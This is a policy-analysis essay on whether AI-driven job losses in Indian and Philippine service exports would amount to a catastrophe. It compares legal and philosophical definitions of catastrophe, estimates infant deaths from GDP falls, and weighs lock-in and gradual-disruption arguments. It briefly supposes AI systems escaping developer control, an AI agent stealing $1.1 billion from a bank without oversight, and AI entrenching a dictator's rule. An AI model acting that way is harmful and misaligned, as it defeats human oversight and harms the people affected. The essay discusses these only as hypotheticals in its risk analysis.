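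A technology's effect on offshoring depends on what it replaces. Cheap phone calls let workers talk to people from far away, while robots replace the workers. AI can do either. Translation software could let a Brazilian accountant work for a German client, and a voice agent could take over her job. Past cases don't show whether offshoring will rise or fall, because no earlier technology did both so well.

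### How far the comparison with AI goes

The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the steam engine, which helped some countries become far richer than others during the nineteenth century. It says there was almost no income gap between regions in 1800, which exaggerates the role of the machines. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues (2015) estimate that Indian income per person was already falling behind Britain's before the factories, and that it dropped from more than 60 percent of the British level in 1600 to less than 15 percent in 1871.

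AI most closely resembles earlier automation in how workers could lose their jobs. Indian spinners and Mexican machine operators lost work to machines they had never seen, and call-centre agents could lose theirs the same way.

AI could spread much faster, however. British factories took decades to drive out Indian cloth, and the Mexican losses after 2000 averaged about 18,000 jobs a year. Installing and adapting a factory robot typically costs another 40 to 150 percent of its price. A voice agent also takes work to set up, but the company can then use it on every call at little extra cost. Mexican workers who lost factory jobs could look for work in services, but AI threatens some of the better jobs there.

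Lower-income economies today have some advantages that colonial India lacked. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, whereas a firm in Dhaka can download an open-weight model. Most governments also set their own taxes and tariffs. But a tariff protects only the home market. An independent India could have taxed British cloth arriving in Bombay, but the Philippines cannot tax a voice agent that an American bank uses to answer American customers.

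## Whether the harm would be catastrophic or serious

If AI took over half the work that India and the Philippines do for foreign clients within five years, the two countries together would earn $143 billion a year less. About 3.3 million people would lose their jobs if employment fell in line with revenue. These losses would be far worse than anything in the hiring records so far. Whether they would be a catastrophe depends partly on the definition, since lawmakers and philosophers have defined the word for different purposes.

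### Four definitions

California's lawmakers set the lowest threshold. Their 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law's text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

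The 3.3 million lost jobs would not count as catastrophic under SB 53, because closing a call centre isn't on the law's list of covered conduct, the separate decisions of thousands of clients aren't a single incident, and a lost wage isn't lost property. The law also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, which matters for the concentration claim because a government could gain a lot of power through AI without breaking any law.

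The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without setting a threshold for deaths or financial losses. It means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely along the value chain. Mass job losses might count as harm to society as a whole, but because the definition is tied to the EU market, a regulator would have to stretch it to cover jobs lost in a lower-income country such as the Philippines. The 2025 code of practice for developers also singles out four other risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

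In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord set a much higher bar by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and any collapse or tyranny from which people never recover. The job losses would not qualify, because Indians and Filipinos could eventually build other industries. Permanence matters more than the number of deaths, so a permanent world dictatorship could count even if it killed few people, and a plague that killed a billion might not if the survivors recovered.

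Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković used a looser standard in their book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They wrote that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not be a global catastrophe, but one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would be. They left the range in between undefined. Applying their standard to the job losses requires at least a rough estimate of the deaths those losses would cause.

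### Estimating the jobs and the deaths

About 3 billion of the 6.8 billion people in lower-income economies have jobs, assuming that 44 percent of the total population works. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of those jobs. That would be about 135 million jobs, though employers may never automate some of them.

If a third of those 135 million jobs disappeared over ten years, the loss would be 4.5 million a year. Employment growth of 1 percent a year would add about 30 million jobs annually, so AI would offset about 15 percent of the growth. If all 135 million disappeared, it would offset 45 percent. That would be a very serious problem in countries where many young people already can't find formal work.

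Losing income can also kill people in poorer countries. *Estimated impact of the 2020 economic downturn on under-5 mortality* reviews research that found economic downturns raise child mortality in low- and middle-income countries but not in high-income ones. Poorer families have less to fall back on when they need food or a doctor, and their governments often cut health spending during downturns.

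Baird, Friedman and Schady (2009), in *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality in the Developing World*, used records of 1.7 million births in 59 countries to test whether babies were more likely to die in years when their country's GDP per head was below its usual trend. On average, a 1 percent fall in GDP per head was associated with 0.24 to 0.40 more infant deaths per 1,000 births, and the increase was larger for girls than for boys.

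Shapira, de Walque and Friedman (2021), in *Projecting excess infant mortality in low- and middle-income countries*, repeated the exercise with 5.2 million births in 83 countries. In the draft they submitted for peer review, a 1 percent fall in GDP per head was associated with 0.48 more infant deaths per 1,000 births in low-income countries, 0.24 in lower-middle-income countries and 0.16 in upper-middle-income countries.

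These figures apply to falls in GDP, and a country's GDP is much more likely to fall when foreign clients withdraw work than when local firms automate their own. An estimate of deaths from lost service exports is therefore better supported than one for all 135 million jobs.

The estimate for the two countries uses these assumptions:

1. Half of each industry's foreign revenue disappears and nothing replaces it. All of the Philippine industry's $40 billion comes from abroad.
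2. India's GDP is about $4.1 trillion, and the Philippine industry produces 8 percent of the country's GDP.
3. Each dollar of lost revenue lowers GDP by a dollar. Former call-centre agents would in fact produce something in their next jobs, but local businesses would also lose customers.
4. Each 1 percent fall in GDP causes 0.24 more infant deaths per 1,000 births in both countries.
5. India has 24.2 million births a year, the figure Shapira and colleagues used, and the Philippines has about 1.5 million.

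| | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue a year | $123 billion | $20 billion |
| Fall in GDP | 3% | 4% |
| Extra infant deaths per 1,000 births | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Extra infant deaths a year | 17,500 | 1,400 |

The total is about 19,000 infant deaths a year, or 190,000 if the effect lasted ten years. That is about one-fiftieth of the 10 million deaths in Bostrom and Ćirković's definition of a global catastrophe. The lost revenue would take 70 years to reach the $10 trillion in the same definition.

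The true number could be much lower. Past downturns often hurt farmers and the urban poor, while outsourcing workers are mostly educated and their babies are safer to begin with. Many of the births in the data also date from when infant mortality was much higher. Shapira and colleagues used their method to project about 267,000 extra infant deaths in 2020 from the pandemic's economic damage. The United Nations group that estimates child mortality later found no clear rise in young children's deaths in the countries with data for that year, although the poorest countries had the least data.

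The estimate may also be too low. With the highest of Baird and colleagues' figures, 0.40, the total would be about 31,000 a year. The calculation also leaves out older children and adults. *Economic shocks predict increases in child wasting prevalence* presents some evidence that urban children are more sensitive to such shocks, and outsourcing is an urban industry. According to *Early-life local labor market conditions and old-age male mortality*, when New England lost its textile mills, infant mortality in the counties that depended on them most rose by about 2.9 deaths per 1,000 births, from an average of 80. This was a rise of nearly 4 percent in a rich country, at a time when few people had any safety net.

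By the same arithmetic, extra infant deaths would reach 10 million if GDP per head fell by about 30 percent in all lower-income economies and stayed that low for ten years. These economies have roughly 120 million births a year. At Shapira and colleagues' average of 0.23 extra deaths per 1,000 births for each 1 percent fall in GDP per head, a million extra infant deaths a year would take 36 successive 1 percent falls, which compound to about 30 percent. If other age groups accounted for half the deaths, a fall of about 17 percent would be enough. These falls are far larger than those in ordinary recessions, so the method may not work for them.

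A loss of $10 trillion would be much easier to reach. Lower-income economies other than China produce about $20 trillion a year, so if their GDP were 4.5 percent lower, they would lose $10 trillion in about 11 years. Around 1.3 million more babies would die over that time. This would meet Bostrom and Ćirković's standard for economic loss but not for deaths.

Growth saves lives in the same way. IMF economists Cerutti and colleagues projected that AI could raise GDP in low-income countries by 0.9 to 2.7 percent over ten years. These countries have about 23 million births a year. If each 1 percent rise in GDP prevents 0.48 infant deaths per 1,000 births, AI would prevent 10,000 to 30,000 infant deaths a year by the end of that period. So AI could save about as many babies in countries like Malawi and Niger as would die because of it in countries like India and the Philippines. The families who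 lost their income would not benefit, and both projections are uncertain.

### Whether governments could absorb the loss

Few workers in poorer countries have insurance against losing their income. The ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* found that 85.9 percent of people in high-income countries had at least one kind of social protection, such as a pension or sickness benefit, compared with 32.4 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 9.7 percent in low-income ones. Even people who are covered in these poorer countries often have no protection against unemployment.

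Outsourcing workers are better placed than most because they have formal jobs and pay social security contributions. The Philippine system pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own half their insured salary for up to two months. Extending this to six months for all 950,000 Filipinos who lost their jobs in the example would cost about $1.4 billion, or only 0.3 percent of GDP, assuming they earned $500 a month. UNDP lists the Philippines and Viet Nam as countries that face displacement "without fiscal buffers", but this seems too pessimistic about temporary support.

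Permanent losses would be harder to deal with. If the former agents never found work that paid as well, the state would have to either support them indefinitely or let their families become poorer. It would also have less tax revenue, as in the hypothetical state that lost 17.5 percent of its income. A cook who sells lunch outside a call centre would probably get nothing, because she never paid contributions. Governments can reach people like her with cash transfers, but they need to know who has lost income, and informal workers have no payslips to show it.

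Such payments would probably save lives. *The combined effect of social pensions and cash transfers on child mortality* uses two decades of Brazilian data to project what would happen in a long economic crisis. If Brazil expanded its cash transfers and pensions, mortality among children under five would be about 24 percent lower in 2030 than if the government continued with austerity. The projection covers only one middle-income country, which already had large, well-run programmes, but it suggests that a government's response to a loss of income could matter as much as the loss.

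Governments would struggle to pay for this by taxing the AI companies. Under international rules, a country can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has an office or some other fixed presence there. An AI company can sell subscriptions in Nairobi without one. Multinationals also shift more than a third of the profits they make outside their home countries to tax havens, according to an estimate by Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman in *The Missing Profits of Nations*.

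Some governments tax foreign companies' sales instead. Kenya's tax on foreign digital companies takes about 3 percent of what they earn from Kenyan customers. If a Kenyan bank spends $1 million a year on AI software, the state gets about $30,000, compared with $200,000 if the bank had spent the money on staff and the state collected 20 percent of their pay. Such taxes also cause disputes with the United States, and India scrapped its levy on online advertising in 2025 while negotiating over American tariffs. United Nations members are negotiating a tax convention that could give poorer countries more rights to tax, but to work well, any new rules would need the support of the countries where the companies are based.

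None of these taxes would apply to the money an American bank saves by automating its own calls. The Philippines could recover that money only if the United States shared it, and foreign aid has been falling. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, and that year the OECD projected that aid from rich countries would fall by 9 to 17 percent.

The countries least able to absorb a loss mostly have fewer service exports to lose. Low-income countries have weak safety nets but few call centres, while India and the Philippines have many call centres and more capable governments. The poorest countries would be more exposed if AI spread to physical work or reduced the price of the goods they export.

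### The argument that it would be a catastrophe

The service-export case falls well short of a global catastrophe, so anyone who expects one has to argue that the harm would go much further. The argument has four premises:

1. AI would reduce incomes across most lower-income economies, not only in export services.
2. The people affected would be unable to reverse the change.
3. Nobody outside would make up the loss.
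4. The harms would build on one another faster than countries could recover.

The first premise depends mostly on physical work. The World Bank finds that AI has not yet replaced large numbers of workers in most developing countries, and most jobs there would be exposed only under its advanced scenario. Even then, many people might use AI on their own farms or in their own shops without losing income. A fall of 17 to 30 percent would probably also require capital to leave poorer countries, or a collapse in the prices of what they sell. Alonso and colleagues' model shows that both are possible, but nobody has shown that they would be large enough to cause such a fall.

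The second premise is about lock-in, a word people use in two ways. UNDP's advice on avoiding "vendor lock-in" concerns governments that can't easily switch software suppliers. If a tax office would need three years and $50 million to move its records to another system, its supplier can raise prices by a lot before leaving becomes worthwhile. But the tax office can still leave, and cheaper software or open-weight models might make switching easier.

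Lock-in in the stronger sense would make the harm permanent. *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how it could happen. Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, his successors wanted something different, the people revolted or another country intervened. Advanced AI could remove the first three causes. A ruler could write his goals into AI systems that don't age, keep copies to check that the goals hadn't changed, and have the systems run the police and army. The last cause would disappear only if no other country were strong enough to intervene.

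This argument concerns AI far more capable than today's and an actor that dominates the whole world. A small country's president who used imported surveillance software would still face neighbours, sanctions and suppliers who could stop updating the software. Lower-income economies are more likely to end up permanently powerless if a lock-in happens in the United States or China first. A Chinese lock-in would also directly determine the future of 1.4 billion people in this group.

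History offers some support for both sides of the second premise. British rule in India ended after nearly two centuries, so even extreme dependence was reversible, but several generations died before then. British rulers also relied on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and AI could remove this kind of reliance on local people.

The third premise has become more plausible since aid started falling. Hadshar fears that rich countries would refuse to help. They could afford to, but they would have to be willing to pay every year. About 800 million people live in extreme poverty, and giving each of them a dollar a day would cost $292 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of rich countries' output. That is somewhat more than rich countries gave in all forms of aid in 2024. If AI doubled rich countries' output, the same payment would cost only 0.2 percent of it.

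The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, defends the fourth premise. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a superintelligent AI taking over, with an "accumulative" one, where smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies and governments until one more shock causes a collapse. While Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, Kasirzadeh argues that many harms that seem minor in isolation could also lead to one.

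Whether a government can withstand several shocks depends on how quickly it recovers between them as well as on their size. Suppose it can borrow enough to cover a 10 percent fall in revenue, and it loses 5 percent when call centres close, 4 percent when remittances fall and 3 percent in a drought. It could cover any one of these losses, but together they come to 12 percent, and it can no longer pay its nurses or police. If it recovered 2 percentage points after each of the first two shocks, the shortfall would never exceed 8 percent and it could keep paying them.

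Kasirzadeh's own illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and smaller countries must join one or be isolated. Disinformation and surveillance have destroyed much of the public's trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, markets crash, riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

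Humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisation, but Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, however, because world output passed its 2019 level in 2021. It shows that shocks can spread very fast, but also that connected countries can share vaccines, money and knowledge to recover.

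The scenario also assumes that the share of jobs lost will be nearly nine times the share that the World Bank says generative AI could automate in lower-income economies today. Job losses alone don't cause the collapse, which is set off by a cyberattack on three continents. The scenario helps explain why several moderate harms could be worse than their sum. It gives no probability, and Kasirzadeh says more research is needed to identify the thresholds at which countries could no longer recover.

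Lower-income economies would suffer a catastrophe they never recover from only if several premises were all true. If the first three each had a one-in-three chance, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance of all three would be about 4 percent. These odds are invented, and someone who expected AI to do nearly all work by 2040 would choose much higher ones. But even a 4 percent chance of permanent ruin for billions of people would justify a lot of effort to prevent it.

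### The argument that countries would recover

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will change work a lot, but over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a better model doesn't transform an economy by itself. Companies have to turn it into reliable products, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Factories took a long time to benefit from electricity because they had to be redesigned. Narayanan and Kapoor cite estimates that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

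In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. Radiology employment is now expected to grow for decades. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argues that AI won't replace programmers either, even though it is best at programming.

If they are right, countries would have time to adapt. If the Philippines lost 950,000 jobs over twenty years rather than five, it would lose 47,500 a year, fewer than the 80,000 the industry added in 2025. Many workers would retire or leave before their jobs disappeared, and schools could prepare students for other work.

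Other evidence suggests that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. According to the World Bank, rich countries began using steam engines about 80 years before lower-income countries adopted them widely. The gap was 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Narayanan would reply that visiting a chatbot is very different from reorganising a company around it, and the low share of working hours spent using AI supports him.

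In service exports, the speed of displacement depends on how quickly clients in rich countries adopt AI, which depends on how much each client has to change. A bank has to test a voice agent, satisfy its regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Students who bought essays from Kenyan writers faced none of these delays, and the writers were losing income within a year of ChatGPT's release. Freelancers are therefore at more immediate risk than call-centre agents.

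Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the social effects of AI are hard to predict. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they note that harmful relationships with AI companions surprised most observers, while widely predicted election manipulation hasn't materialised. Slow change can also be harmful. Gradual disempowerment, for example, would happen over many years.

Narayanan's main policy recommendation is resilience, by which he means protecting a free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy. He opposes keeping advanced AI in a few hands for safety, because this would concentrate corporate and government power. Competition among AI suppliers could make many of the economic harms reversible, but it would do little to bring back export jobs.

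The World Bank is the most optimistic of the major institutions. When it released its 2026 report, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said, "AI has thrown developing economies a lifeline, and they should seize it". The bank says average growth in these economies is at its weakest in three decades, and that AI could help them achieve in ten years what might otherwise take a century. It expects the largest gains to come from small, cheap tools.

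Some of these tools have produced good results. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts helped some small farmers save as much as $560 each. Kenya's courts use AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators. But few of the projects have been large enough to affect a country's growth, and good evaluations are rare. Only 0.2 percent of articles about AI in healthcare measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The World Bank says there is little definitive evidence that AI is speeding up growth or creating more and better jobs.

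UNDP warns of a "Next Great Divergence", in which rich countries adopt AI faster and have more money to deal with its disruptions. In some high-income countries, two in three people already use AI tools, compared with about 5 percent in many low-income ones. UNDP expects poorer governments to rely on foreign systems they can't audit and to have less money for retraining workers. But it also says divergence is not inevitable and that AI could add around 2 percentage points to annual GDP growth in Asia and the Pacific.

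These verdicts are compatible. The World Bank mainly compares how poorer countries would do with and without AI, while UNDP compares them with richer countries. If AI raised incomes by 3 percent in Kenya and by 6 percent in the United States, both would be right. Neither institution predicts a catastrophe, and both say the outcome depends heavily on what governments do. Both also advise and fund governments, so they have a reason to emphasise problems that policy can solve.

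### What experts expect

Experts disagree more about how fast AI will disrupt work than about whether it will. A review from the Carnegie Endowment divides them into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar work within about ten years. The "patient", including Narayanan and Kapoor, expect gradual change over several decades. The "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates. Even the alarmed focus mainly on white-collar work, which employs relatively few people in the poorest countries.

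*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. About 71 percent said that AI worsening economic inequality deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, 73 percent said the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 86 percent said so about AI spreading false information.

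This shows that worry about inequality and political control is common among AI researchers. But the question combined likelihood and severity, so a respondent could choose "extreme concern" for a likely harm of moderate size or an unlikely disaster. The researchers are also experts in building AI, and few of them study labour markets or politics in lower-income economies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists labour market effects among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. It found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for younger workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. It notes that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the losses. The 2025 edition had separate sections on market concentration and on the gap in AI research between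 countries, but the 2026 edition focuses on fewer risks and has neither.

### Whose catastrophe

The global thresholds make it hard for harm to a poor country to count as a catastrophe. Malawi, with more than 20 million people and an economy of about $12 billion a year, could lose its entire output for more than 800 years before the total reached $10 trillion. The definition measures economic losses in dollars, even though a loss that a rich country could absorb might destroy a poor one.

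The table compares how the four definitions would probably treat three events.

| Event | Bostrom and Ćirković | Ord | SB 53 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and the Philippines lose half their service exports | Too small | No | No | Unclear |
| A country like Malawi permanently loses half its income | Too small | No | No | Unlikely |
| An AI agent steals $1.1 billion from an American bank without human oversight | Too small | No | Yes | Probably |

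California's law, which applies to many of the largest AI developers, would count the theft as a catastrophe but not the ruin of a whole country. This is partly justified. Lawmakers wanted a clear rule about what developers must assess and report, and no developer could calculate its share of the blame for unemployment in Malawi. Ord wanted to identify the rare events that could end humanity's future. If every severe recession counted as an existential catastrophe, the term would no longer help anyone decide what to prevent first.

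These definitions become a problem when people use them to decide which harms matter. Baird, Friedman and Schady (2007), in *Infant mortality over the business cycle in the developing world*, roughly calculated that large falls in GDP may have caused more than a million extra infant deaths in developing countries since 1980. Those deaths would fall short of Bostrom and Ćirković's 10 million, and few people outside the countries concerned treated them as a global catastrophe. The World Bank similarly warns developing countries not to copy the priorities of rich ones, which focus on mass job losses or winning the race to build the most advanced AI. This is also a reason not to exaggerate the danger, since a government that feared AI too much might turn down tools that could save lives.

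A fairer test would compare the loss with the size of a country's economy and with the crises it has already survived. Philippine output fell by about 7 percent in both 1984 and 1985, during a debt crisis under the dictator Ferdinand Marcos, and by 9.5 percent in 2020. Losing half of its service exports would cost the country about 4 percent of GDP, a serious national setback but smaller than either of those downturns. In Kasirzadeh's terms, it could still be one of the shocks that leave a country weaker before the next one. Philippine output was back above its 2019 level by 2022 because people could return to shops, restaurants and offices when the lockdowns ended. Call centres that had lost their clients to software would probably not reopen, so the country would have to develop other exports.
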